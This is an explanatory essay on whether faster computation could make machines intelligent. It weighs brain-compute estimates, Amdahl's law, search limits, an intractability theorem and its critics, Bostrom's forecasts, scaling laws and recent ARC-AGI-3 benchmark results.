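### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

To apply the formula to a machine that thinks like a person, we need to know how much arithmetic human thinking takes. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarises four ways to estimate this in FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, per second).

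| Method | How it works | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals between neurons and allow some arithmetic for each | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Functional | Find a program that does the job of a small part of the brain, then scale up | $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$ from the retina, $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ from the visual cortex |
| Limit | Work out how much computing the brain's energy could pay for | At most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ |
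| Communication | Compare how quickly brains and supercomputers move information around | $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. A brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. The brain's synapses therefore receive between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ spikes per second in total. If modelling the effect of each spike takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. This range leaves some room for computing whether each neuron fires, and he thinks it plausibly covers learning too.

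The functional estimates depend on very uncertain guesses. One starts from an image-recognition program that would need $10^{10}$ FLOP/s to label ten pictures per second, about as many as a person can recognise. Carlsmith then guesses how much of the visual cortex does this job, and how much better the program would have to be to match a person. He calls those numbers "very made-up".

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature the minimum is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases at least one bit per operation, but some methods of computing erase very few, so this figure is not a strict upper limit on how much arithmetic it would take to match a brain.

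Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than $10^{21}$. He stresses that the science is far from settled. The lower number could be far too low, because running a network like the one that copied a single cortical neuron for every neuron in the brain might take about $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. That network is shallow enough to run very fast, but each layer requires a huge number of operations.

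The estimate assumes that the machine has plenty of memory and can move data around without delay, and that somebody has already written or trained the right software. Training a program can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about $10^{10}$ operations to classify one picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many. In 2020 a supercomputer called Fugaku could already do $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, but no one could make it think like a person.

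Suppose, though, that the right software existed and $10^{15}$ FLOP/s was enough to run it at human speed. One H100 could do enough arithmetic for one mind. Running that mind 10,000 times faster would take at least $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100s drawing 7 megawatts. The number of chips would vary from 100 at the low end of the mechanistic range to a million at the high end.

The chips would also have to communicate very quickly. At 10,000 times human speed, a neural step of 5 milliseconds has to finish in 500 nanoseconds. That is not much longer than the 350 nanoseconds a message takes to travel between two chips in Nvidia's rack. So Yudkowsky and Soares's figure is close to the most that current hardware could manage for a brain-like machine spread over many chips, even though a single transistor can switch much faster than this requires.

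### Speed on tasks that people can also do

Comparing speeds makes sense only for work that both sides can do. A calculator multiplies faster than any language model, but nobody would say it thinks faster in general. Designers can also make a language model faster by giving it fewer layers, but its answers get worse. Several people who replied to Erdil therefore suggested looking only at tasks that people and machines can both complete, and one claimed that once AI can do a task at all, it is far faster than people.

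Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Erdil argued that a program on a home computer could have done the same, but only with vastly more time to think than its human opponent. (Another commenter doubted that, because strong human players made better use of extra time than the programs did.) A machine can therefore match people's ability but take longer. Chess programs later became both better and faster than people, so this stage may be short.

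The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025 allow a comparison between a machine and people on long, difficult tasks. Teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. Google DeepMind entered a version of its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think under the contest's rules, and reported that it solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. It did not solve the other two, and the winning student team solved 11.

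Any team that solved eight problems did so within five hours, so Gemini was at most about seven times faster than those teams over its first eight. That is far below 10,000, and well below its advantage in producing text. The likely reason is that it took many more steps, one after another. Models of this kind solve hard problems by writing out very long chains of reasoning, often several at once. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write 135,000 tokens in a row in 45 minutes, about the length of a short novel. A student who sees the right approach after a few minutes' thought has probably taken far fewer steps. Google did not disclose how much hardware it used, so we can't tell from this result how much faster the model could have gone.

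### Amdahl's law

Even a very fast thinker has to wait for other things. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If $f$ is the share of the original time that stays the same, and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{s}}.$$

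Suppose that 10% of a project can't be sped up and the rest becomes 10,000 times faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{0.1 + \dfrac{0.9}{10{,}000}} = 9.99.$$

If the project used to take 100 days, the 90 days of thinking shrink to 13 minutes, but the other 10 days remain. Making the thinking a million times faster would save less than 13 more minutes. For the whole project to go 1,000 times faster, the part that doesn't speed up could take no more than about a thousandth of the original time.

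Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses the mode to read logs and prepare fixes when something breaks, while engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment. The model may finish its part up to 14 times faster, but the engineers still need as much time as before to decide whether to trust the fix.

The engineer who proposed dedicated circuits gave a larger example. In it, an AI does ten years of work on a new engine in a day and comes up with 1,000 designs. A factory needs a month to make them, and testing them under extreme loads takes another month. If the AI needs ten such rounds, the project takes about 20 months. People would have needed 100 years, so the AI is about 60 times faster, even though it thinks thousands of times faster.

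Another commenter objected that a fast thinker wouldn't organise the work this way. With centuries of thinking time between experiments, it could choose the most informative ones, build much better simulations, and favour designs that are quick to test. This is a fair criticism of the example, because Amdahl's law assumes the steps stay the same. But the engineer noted that cutting the number of rounds from ten to about three would only triple the gain, and that simulations are no better than the data behind them. Some of that data comes from living cells that take days or weeks to grow.

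How much waiting would limit a faster mind depends on the field. A mathematician who needs only paper hardly waits for anything, so a faster mathematical mind would get nearly the full benefit of its speed. A faster mind designing AI chips would gain much less, because a factory takes months to make each new version.

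## Can speed by itself make a system intelligent?

Turing believed that the computers of 1950 were already fast enough to play his imitation game well. He estimated that their parts most like nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which gave a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed elsewhere. But the machines needed more memory. He doubted that good play would take more than a billion binary digits, and the computer in Manchester had about 165,000, but he expected engineers to make up the difference. The remaining problem, he wrote, was mainly programming.

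He also estimated the size of that problem. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so in fifty years sixty people could write

$$1{,}000 \times 60 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{9}\ \text{digits},$$

provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for something like a child's mind and then educating it.

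Turing's thousand-fold speed margin applied to single parts, not to the whole machine. The Manchester computer did roughly a thousand operations per second, while Carlsmith thinks that matching a brain probably takes no more than $10^{15}$, a trillion times as many. A program for the imitation game might need much less than a brain does, but Turing had little evidence that a thousand operations per second would be enough. He had better grounds for thinking that speed would be useless without the right program.

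### Calculators and fast dogs

Like the odd–even machine, a pocket calculator made a million times faster would only give the same answers sooner. It still couldn't translate a menu or plan a holiday.

The calculator is an easy case because it has no general abilities to speed up. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge considered a harder case, a dog, which can learn, remember and pursue goals. He imagined running its mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. The dog would probably still not learn algebra, though it might learn a great deal about smells.

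This is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without algebra, so a lack of results after a long time doesn't prove a lack of ability. But people eventually developed algebra by building on what others had worked out, while dogs have lived alongside people for at least 15,000 years without learning any. More time helps only a mind that can use what it has learned to reach the next idea.

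Vinge used the example of the dog to explain why he expected the most important machines to be more than sped-up human minds. He added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

A general-purpose computer differs from both the calculator and the dog because it can run any program that fits in its memory. Speed can then make a useless program useful. A program that takes a week to forecast tomorrow's weather is useless, but on a computer a thousand times faster it would finish in ten minutes. So speed can give a machine a new ability if someone already has the right program, but may achieve very little otherwise. Greer (2013) observed in *Turing* that computers calculated far faster than brains but still had trouble with speech, vision and common sense. Computers have since become much better at all three, which required new programs and training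 methods at least as much as faster chips.

### What a million-fold speed-up buys

A fast computer can partly make up for a lack of insight by trying every possibility. Greer notes that chess programs examine thousands of positions or more, while human players consider tens.

An average chess position allows about 35 legal moves. To look $n$ moves ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately, a program that tries everything has to examine about $35^n$ positions. If the computer becomes a million times faster, it can look further ahead by

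$$\frac{\log 10^{6}}{\log 35} \approx 3.9\ \text{moves}.$$

That is about two more moves by each player.

Around 1980 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, made versions of his chess program Belle play one another while looking different numbers of moves ahead. Each extra move added roughly 200 rating points, enough to score about 75% against the weaker version. A faster chess program can look further ahead in the same time, so it plays better under a time limit, although the gains tend to shrink the further it looks.

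A better method can speed up a computation as much as a faster machine can. If a chess move lets your opponent take your queen without giving anything up, you can usually reject it without studying your opponent's other replies. Chess programs do this systematically with alpha–beta pruning. An exhaustive search eight moves ahead examines about 2.3 trillion positions. In the best case, pruning finds the same move after examining only 3 million, which is equivalent to making the computer 750,000 times faster.

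Other problems double in size with each added element. Suppose a charity is choosing which projects to fund, and the projects affect one another in such complicated ways that it has to check every combination. Each new project doubles the number of combinations. A computer that checks a billion per second can handle 40 projects in 18 minutes. Since $2^{20}$ is about a million, a computer a million times faster could handle 60 projects in the same time. With 100 projects, the faster computer would take about 40 million years.

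| Steps needed for a problem of size $n$ | What a million-fold speed-up buys |
|---|---|
| $n$ | A problem a million times larger |
| $n^2$ | A problem 1,000 times larger |
| $n^3$ | A problem 100 times larger |
| $2^n$ | 20 more elements |
| $35^n$ | About 4 more moves |

Some large problems can be solved despite explosive growth in the number of possibilities. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem, even though the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. They ruled out huge groups of routes by proof, without checking each one. Often a fairly short route is good enough. People face the same explosive growth, so it gives no reason to think that machines must stop at the human level.

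Speed cannot make it feasible to find an intelligent program by trying every possible one. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of programs, so a computer that is a million times faster can search programs only about 20 digits longer in the same time. Turing thought that the imitation game might take up to a billion digits. Even if every atom in the observable universe had tested $10^{15}$ programs per second since the Big Bang, they would have finished only the programs of up to about 374 digits, which is enough to store a few words of English text.

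A search can go much faster if partial success gives guidance. A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a thief needs at most 100 tries. Turing thought that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a machine's weakness could probably think of a change that would improve it. In modern machine learning, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the machine's errors, then changes each parameter in the direction that reduces them. Faster computers greatly help this kind of search, as long as the successive improvements lead all the way to a solution.

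### The claim that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a theorem that is supposed to show that there can be no such guidance for human intelligence. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so they do not deny that a machine could think in principle. But they claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. If they are right, faster computers will make hardly any difference.

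Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples, free of errors and bias, of situations paired with what people did in them. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists.

The standard for success is also very low. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours, and let $B_s$ be the behaviours that a person might show in situation $s$. The engineer's program, $A$, is good enough if

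$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is a human one, and $n$ is the number of binary digits needed to describe the situation. The last term, $\varepsilon(n)$, is a small advantage over chance that must not shrink too quickly as $n$ grows. For example, an advantage of $1/n^2$ would be enough, which is one in a million for a description of 1,000 digits. The learning method also doesn't have to work every time.

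The proof shows that a method like this would also solve a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. The puzzle supplies pairs, each made up of a string of binary digits and an answer, 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program can work out the answer from the string every time, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of these is guaranteed to be true, and the task is to find out which.

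Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a learning method that works. Anyone could then solve the puzzle as follows:

1. Run the method on the pairs, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
2. Test the resulting program on new pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

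Each step is fast, so the puzzle would be tractable. Since it isn't, the learning method can't exist. (Strictly, Hirahara showed that the puzzle is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most experts believe that there is no quick way, but no one has proved it.)

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will always expose large differences from human behaviour, however impressive the systems seem.

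The main published criticism comes from Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He objects that the answers in Hirahara's puzzle have nothing to do with people and can follow any pattern, provided that a fast program could generate the pairs. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms. To reach the conclusion about AI, the proof would have to show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that can't be learned. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner could use, such as the fact that chess players make legal moves.

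Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to other tasks. The mathematics doesn't refer to human behaviour, so the same argument would show that a program can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection researchers use to test image recognition. A neural network learned to do that in 2012. The argument would even show that no program could learn to tell light pictures from dark ones by their average brightness.

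Turing gave an example of a pattern that is hard to learn. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its output for a new number by studying its earlier outputs. Failing this test would not make a machine less intelligent than a person, because people would fail it too.

One defence of the theorem is that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including Turing's, so human behaviour contains some patterns that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people who follow a long procedure usually write down the steps, and a learner that saw those steps, or the instructions themselves, would have a much easier task. Learning from the final answers alone might well be impossible, but it would be an odd thing to ask of the engineer, like asking for the contents of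 coded messages without the key.

This criticism shows that the theorem fails as a proof about human-like AI, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Nobody has described human behaviour precisely enough to prove whether it is. He stresses that every learning method favours some patterns over others, and that a method suited to human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would fail.

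Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing them was intractable, Guerzhoy argues, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the experts are wrong about which problems are intractable. This is a weaker point against the theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues discuss the task of learning from records of human behaviour, which evolution did not do.

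### Can a mind be too slow?

A machine might have the right program but run it extremely slowly, as in Searle's Chinese room. A language model that uses 35 billion parameters does about 70 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A man who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take about 22,000 years per token.

Dennett argued in "Fast Thinking", an essay in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, that speed matters a great deal to intelligence. In his view, a creature that can't work out what is important in its surroundings in time to act on it isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He thought that only a highly parallel machine, perhaps even one made of the same stuff as a brain, might turn out to be fast enough. He could therefore partly agree with Searle that a program is not enough for a mind. But Dennett's reason was that the program has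 to run quickly enough to control behaviour, while Searle's was that symbols have no meaning of their own.

Dennett is right about any goal with a deadline. Someone who takes an hour to notice a red light can't drive. But some problems have no deadline, and a mind that took a century to prove a theorem would still have proved it. Turing made a similar point about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical computer that he never completed. It would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer, but Turing regarded all digital computers as equivalent in a sense, apart from speed and memory.

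The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland used speed differently in their 1990 reply to Searle in Scientific American. They imagined a critic of the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves, who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and declares the theory false. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate much too slowly and are much too weak for the eye to detect. Waving it five times per second produces waves with a frequency about $10^{14}$ times lower than that of visible light. The Churchlands suggested that we might fail to notice understanding in the Chinese room for a similar reason.

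Searle answered that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain light, whereas symbols by themselves only lead to the next step of the program. Speed plays no part in his argument, so if his premises are true, speeding up the room would not add any understanding.

The Churchlands' example gives us reason to distrust our reaction to a man shuffling paper in the Chinese room, but it doesn't show that speeding him up would create understanding, and they didn't claim that it would. They doubted that ordinary step-by-step programs could think, and had more hope for machines with a parallel design like the brain's. In their example, the slowly moving magnet already produces electromagnetic waves, the same kind of wave as light. By analogy, if a fast room could understand Chinese, perhaps the slow one already does and we can't tell.

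The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in the 1990s that a mind must also time its processes to match its surroundings. His main example was the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms spin faster and swing outwards, partly closing the steam valve. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, calculating a correction and moving the valve. But if each correction came too late, the computer might close the valve just when the engine had begun to slow down, and the engine would surge and stall. A list of the computer's steps in the right order would not reveal this problem, because it would leave out how long each step takes.

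Van Gelder took this as a reason to describe minds by equations for continuous change instead of by programs. For anyone building a machine, though, it is mainly a reason to make the program fast enough, because a machine that finishes early can wait. In conversation, people typically leave about a fifth of a second between speakers. An emulated person running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience this gap as 33 minutes, but could wait. One running at a thousandth of normal speed could keep up only with equally slow speakers.

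### Speed in place of conscious processing

A fast enough machine might do without some of the processing that people need. In the global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux helped to develop, conscious processing makes selected information available throughout the brain, so that a person can reason with it, talk about it and plan around it. This process is slow, and people can consciously attend to very little at once. A fast computer might instead work through many options without any conscious processing. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) uses the human brain as a benchmark for artificial consciousness but does not rule out an artificial form profoundly different from ours.

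Signals in a machine certainly have a large advantage, since light in a vacuum travels about 2.5 million times faster than spikes in the fastest axons. (The speed of light is $3 \times 10^8$ metres or $3 \times 10^{10}$ centimetres per second, and anyone who confuses the two units will get a ratio 100 times too large.)

Conscious attention may help people by picking out a few options worth considering. The chess arithmetic shows that a machine that considered every option would soon have too many, however fast it was, so it would need its own way of choosing what to ignore. Alpha–beta pruning does this for chess, and there is no reason to think that it involves any experience.

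### Mental speed and IQ

People who do simple mental tasks faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the relationship is fairly weak. In 2008 Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants and found an average correlation of about −0.24 between intelligence and the time people took on such tasks. The correlation is negative because higher scores go with shorter times. Its square, about 6%, is the share of the differences in intelligence scores that goes along with differences in speed.

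Some measures of speed do better. In an inspection-time test, two vertical lines of different lengths flash on a screen, and the researcher finds the shortest flash that still lets someone identify the longer line. Responding quickly doesn't improve the score, so the test is less affected by slow fingers. Jennifer Grudnik and John Kranzler combined such studies in 2001 and found a correlation of −0.30 between inspection time and intelligence. The correlation strengthened to −0.51 when they corrected for unreliable tests and for samples in which people's abilities were too similar. At that strength, inspection time would account for about a quarter of the differences in intelligence.

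These correlations don't show that speed makes people intelligent. A healthy brain or good concentration could improve both, and many intelligence tests have time limits that favour quick people. The studies also compare only humans, most of whose times on these tasks are within a factor of two or three of one another, so we can't learn from them what would happen to a mind that ran a million times faster.

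On hard problems, the relationship between speed and intelligence can reverse. In 2023, Michael Schirner, Gustavo Deco and Petra Ritter studied 650 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. The participants had taken a test that involved choosing the missing piece of a visual pattern. Those with higher intelligence scores took longer to solve the difficult problems.

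The researchers also built a computer model of each participant's brain network to look for an explanation. When activity in different regions of the model was less synchronised, its decision circuits settled on an answer too early. With more synchronised activity, they took longer but combined the evidence better. The models are much simpler than real brains, so this is only a possible mechanism. A less interesting explanation is that people who have no idea how to solve a puzzle often guess and move on.

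The high scorers did well on the hard problems by taking more time over them. A faster machine could do the same amount of thinking in less time, or more thinking in the same time. Its answers would improve only if it did more thinking and its program had something useful to do with the extra steps.

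## What have the machines built so far shown?

The two arguments lead to different predictions about the history of AI. If machines can do the processing that makes a brain intelligent, some machine should eventually solve problems across many kinds of task. This prediction has no date, so no number of failures can refute it. If faster computers make machine intelligence achievable, machines should become intelligent soon after the hardware is fast enough. This second prediction is easier to check because Bostrom estimated in the 1990s when that hardware would be available.

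### Bostrom's forecast

Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave two estimates of the brain's processing power. For the higher one, he multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the signals per second at each synapse and the bits per signal:

$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{3}) \times 10^{2} \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17},$$

which he rounded to $10^{17}$ operations per second. His 100 signals per second is far above the average rate in the cortex, so this figure is probably too high. The lower estimate, $10^{14}$, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with a program that finds edges in pictures and scaled up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's later figure of $10^{15}$ lies between the two.

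The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. Reaching $10^{17}$ would take about 16 doublings, which is 16 years (to 2013) if speed doubles every 12 months and 24 years (to 2021) if it doubles every 18 months. Bostrom's dates were slightly later, 2015 and 2024. He gave 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate.

Computers reached the predicted speeds on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed $10^{14}$ operations per second by 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit reached $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ in June 2018. About a hundred H100 chips now match Summit's speed, though the comparison is loose because AI chips work with less precise numbers.

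Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. He made a "wild guess" that by 2012 researchers would know enough about the brain's learning rules and initial wiring to copy them on a computer. He had little hope for backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, which works backwards from each error to the connections that contributed to it. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. He also couldn't see who would supply the detailed corrections it needs.

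The predicted date turned out to be good, but success didn't come from copying the brain closely. The network that learned to classify the ImageNet photographs in 2012 had about 650,000 artificial neurons, and its makers trained it by backpropagation on two graphics cards designed for video games. It borrowed the idea of repeating small detectors across the picture from the visual cortex, but neuroscientists had known about those detectors since around 1960. Closer copies of the brain achieved less. The Blue Brain project, which Bostrom described in a 2005 postscript, aimed to build a replica of a small column of cortex within two or three years. In 2015 it published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons that reproduced some of the tissue's electrical activity but solved no problems.

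In the same postscript, Bostrom reported that computers had passed Moravec's estimate and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This counts against the idea that enough speed produces intelligence, but not decisively. Moravec's estimate may have been too low, and Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines that powerful. He also explained in 2008 that he had only been making the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it less than 50% likely.

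His explanation of why AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s was better supported. He blamed computers that did about a million operations per second, which he compared to an insect's brain. Backpropagation was well known by 1986, and by 1989 researchers were using it to read handwritten digits. It then took more than twenty years, much more computing power and a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs before the same method beat its rivals at recognising objects. So more computing power gave machines a new ability once people had a suitable method.

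However, faster switching contributed little to the later progress. An H100's clock runs at less than 2 gigahertz, while the fastest desktop processors of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz.

### How training turns computing power into ability

People write a training program that searches for a language model's parameters, rather than choosing each one themselves. The training program is much shorter than the program the model runs.

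Suppose the training text contains "The cat sat on the mat". The model receives the first five words and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives "mat" a probability of 0.10, its error, or loss, is

$$-\ln 0.10 = 2.30.$$

The training program then adjusts the parameters to make "mat" more likely. If the probability rises to 0.11, the loss falls to 2.21. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. Bostrom had wondered where the corrections would come from, and here they come from the text, because the program can check each prediction against the word that comes next.

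Each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the changes. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the Turing-test experiment, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}.$$

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured what extra computing buys. As long as the model and its training data grew too, the loss fell roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing. A million times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by

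$$(10^{6})^{-0.05} = 10^{-0.3} \approx 0.5.$$

Small improvements in prediction can bring large improvements at particular tasks. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, a version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time. The full version, which had the same basic design but 175 billion parameters, got all the additions right.

### Thirty years of thinking

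If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations per second, as Carlsmith thinks is roughly right, then by the age of thirty it has done

$$10^{15}\ \tfrac{\text{operations}}{\text{s}} \times 30\ \text{years} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \tfrac{\text{s}}{\text{year}} \approx 10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or twenty times as many as thirty years of brain activity at $10^{15}$ operations per second. This ratio is very uncertain. If the brain's speed is at the low end of Carlsmith's range, $10^{13}$ operations per second, GPT-4's training took 2,000 times as many operations as thirty years of brain activity, but at the high end, $10^{17}$, it took only a fifth as many.

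GPT-4 could state more facts than any thirty-year-old, but it could not have taken over most thirty-year-olds' jobs. So on the central estimate, a machine can do more processing than a person does in half a lifetime and still lack many of the person's abilities. The person did have a head start, because evolution had already shaped their brain over hundreds of millions of years. But that head start was a better initial program, and the comparison was supposed to be about processing power.

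The machine also needs far more data. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years. Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens are roughly 12 trillion words, which is roughly 35,000 times as many.

Newer models use even more computing. Fortune (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, claimed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had first written 300,000, then deleted the post. Each chip does at least $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, so 100,000 of them at full speed could perform the thirty-year total in less than an hour and a half.

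### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that computing power explains most of the progress in AI. Researchers had repeatedly tried to build what people know about chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing, such as search and learning, eventually did much better. He called the lesson bitter because much of the researchers' cleverness had been wasted.

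AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaGo Zero played on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the earlier version had used 48. A better method more than made up for the reduced hardware during play, so greater computing power alone does not explain the improvement.

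The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people were still building in knowledge, through the design of the networks. An image network, for example, applies the same detectors across the whole picture because a designer knew that a cat in the corner of a photograph looks much like a cat in the middle.

The amount of training data also mattered. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had only a quarter as many parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it scored 67.5% on a broad exam where Gopher had scored 60%. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, ten years of better methods would have the same effect as making the hardware roughly 30,000 times more powerful.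 The true rate could be considerably slower or faster, but in either case Sutton's lesson depends on people continuing to find methods that can use the computing.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known critic of the view that scaling, or adding more computing and data, will be enough. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that about half a trillion dollars had gone into this idea and that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says that AI companies have quietly begun to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which work by explicit rules, while saying in public that scaling is enough.

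This makes his claim about pure scaling hard to test, since the companies have never relied on scaling alone. It also doesn't count against the possibility argument, because a machine that combines neural networks with explicit rules is still a machine.

### New games and hard mathematics

The test that caused the most argument in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so a player has to try things, work out the rules and guess what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how few actions a player needs.

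When the test came out in March 2026, the top-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

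| Model and setting | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to "none" | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. Sol's score had also depended heavily on what it could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tripling that score with the same kind of changes.

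The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, and it is still a very large rise from 0.50% six months earlier. The higher figure is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players can remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a true AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even when they won. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and it did so without trying everything very fast. Its notes from runs on the standard harness show that it worked out the rules of a game and recorded them in its own shorthand, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

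Marcus took this as support for his side. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings. He has a point, since he had argued for years that AI would need such models. But ARC Prize says Astra made up the shorthand while playing, so Sutton could just as well claim it as a product of learning.

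Later results go slightly further. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, again with a provider's own harness. He also reports that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with a program that anyone can run offline.

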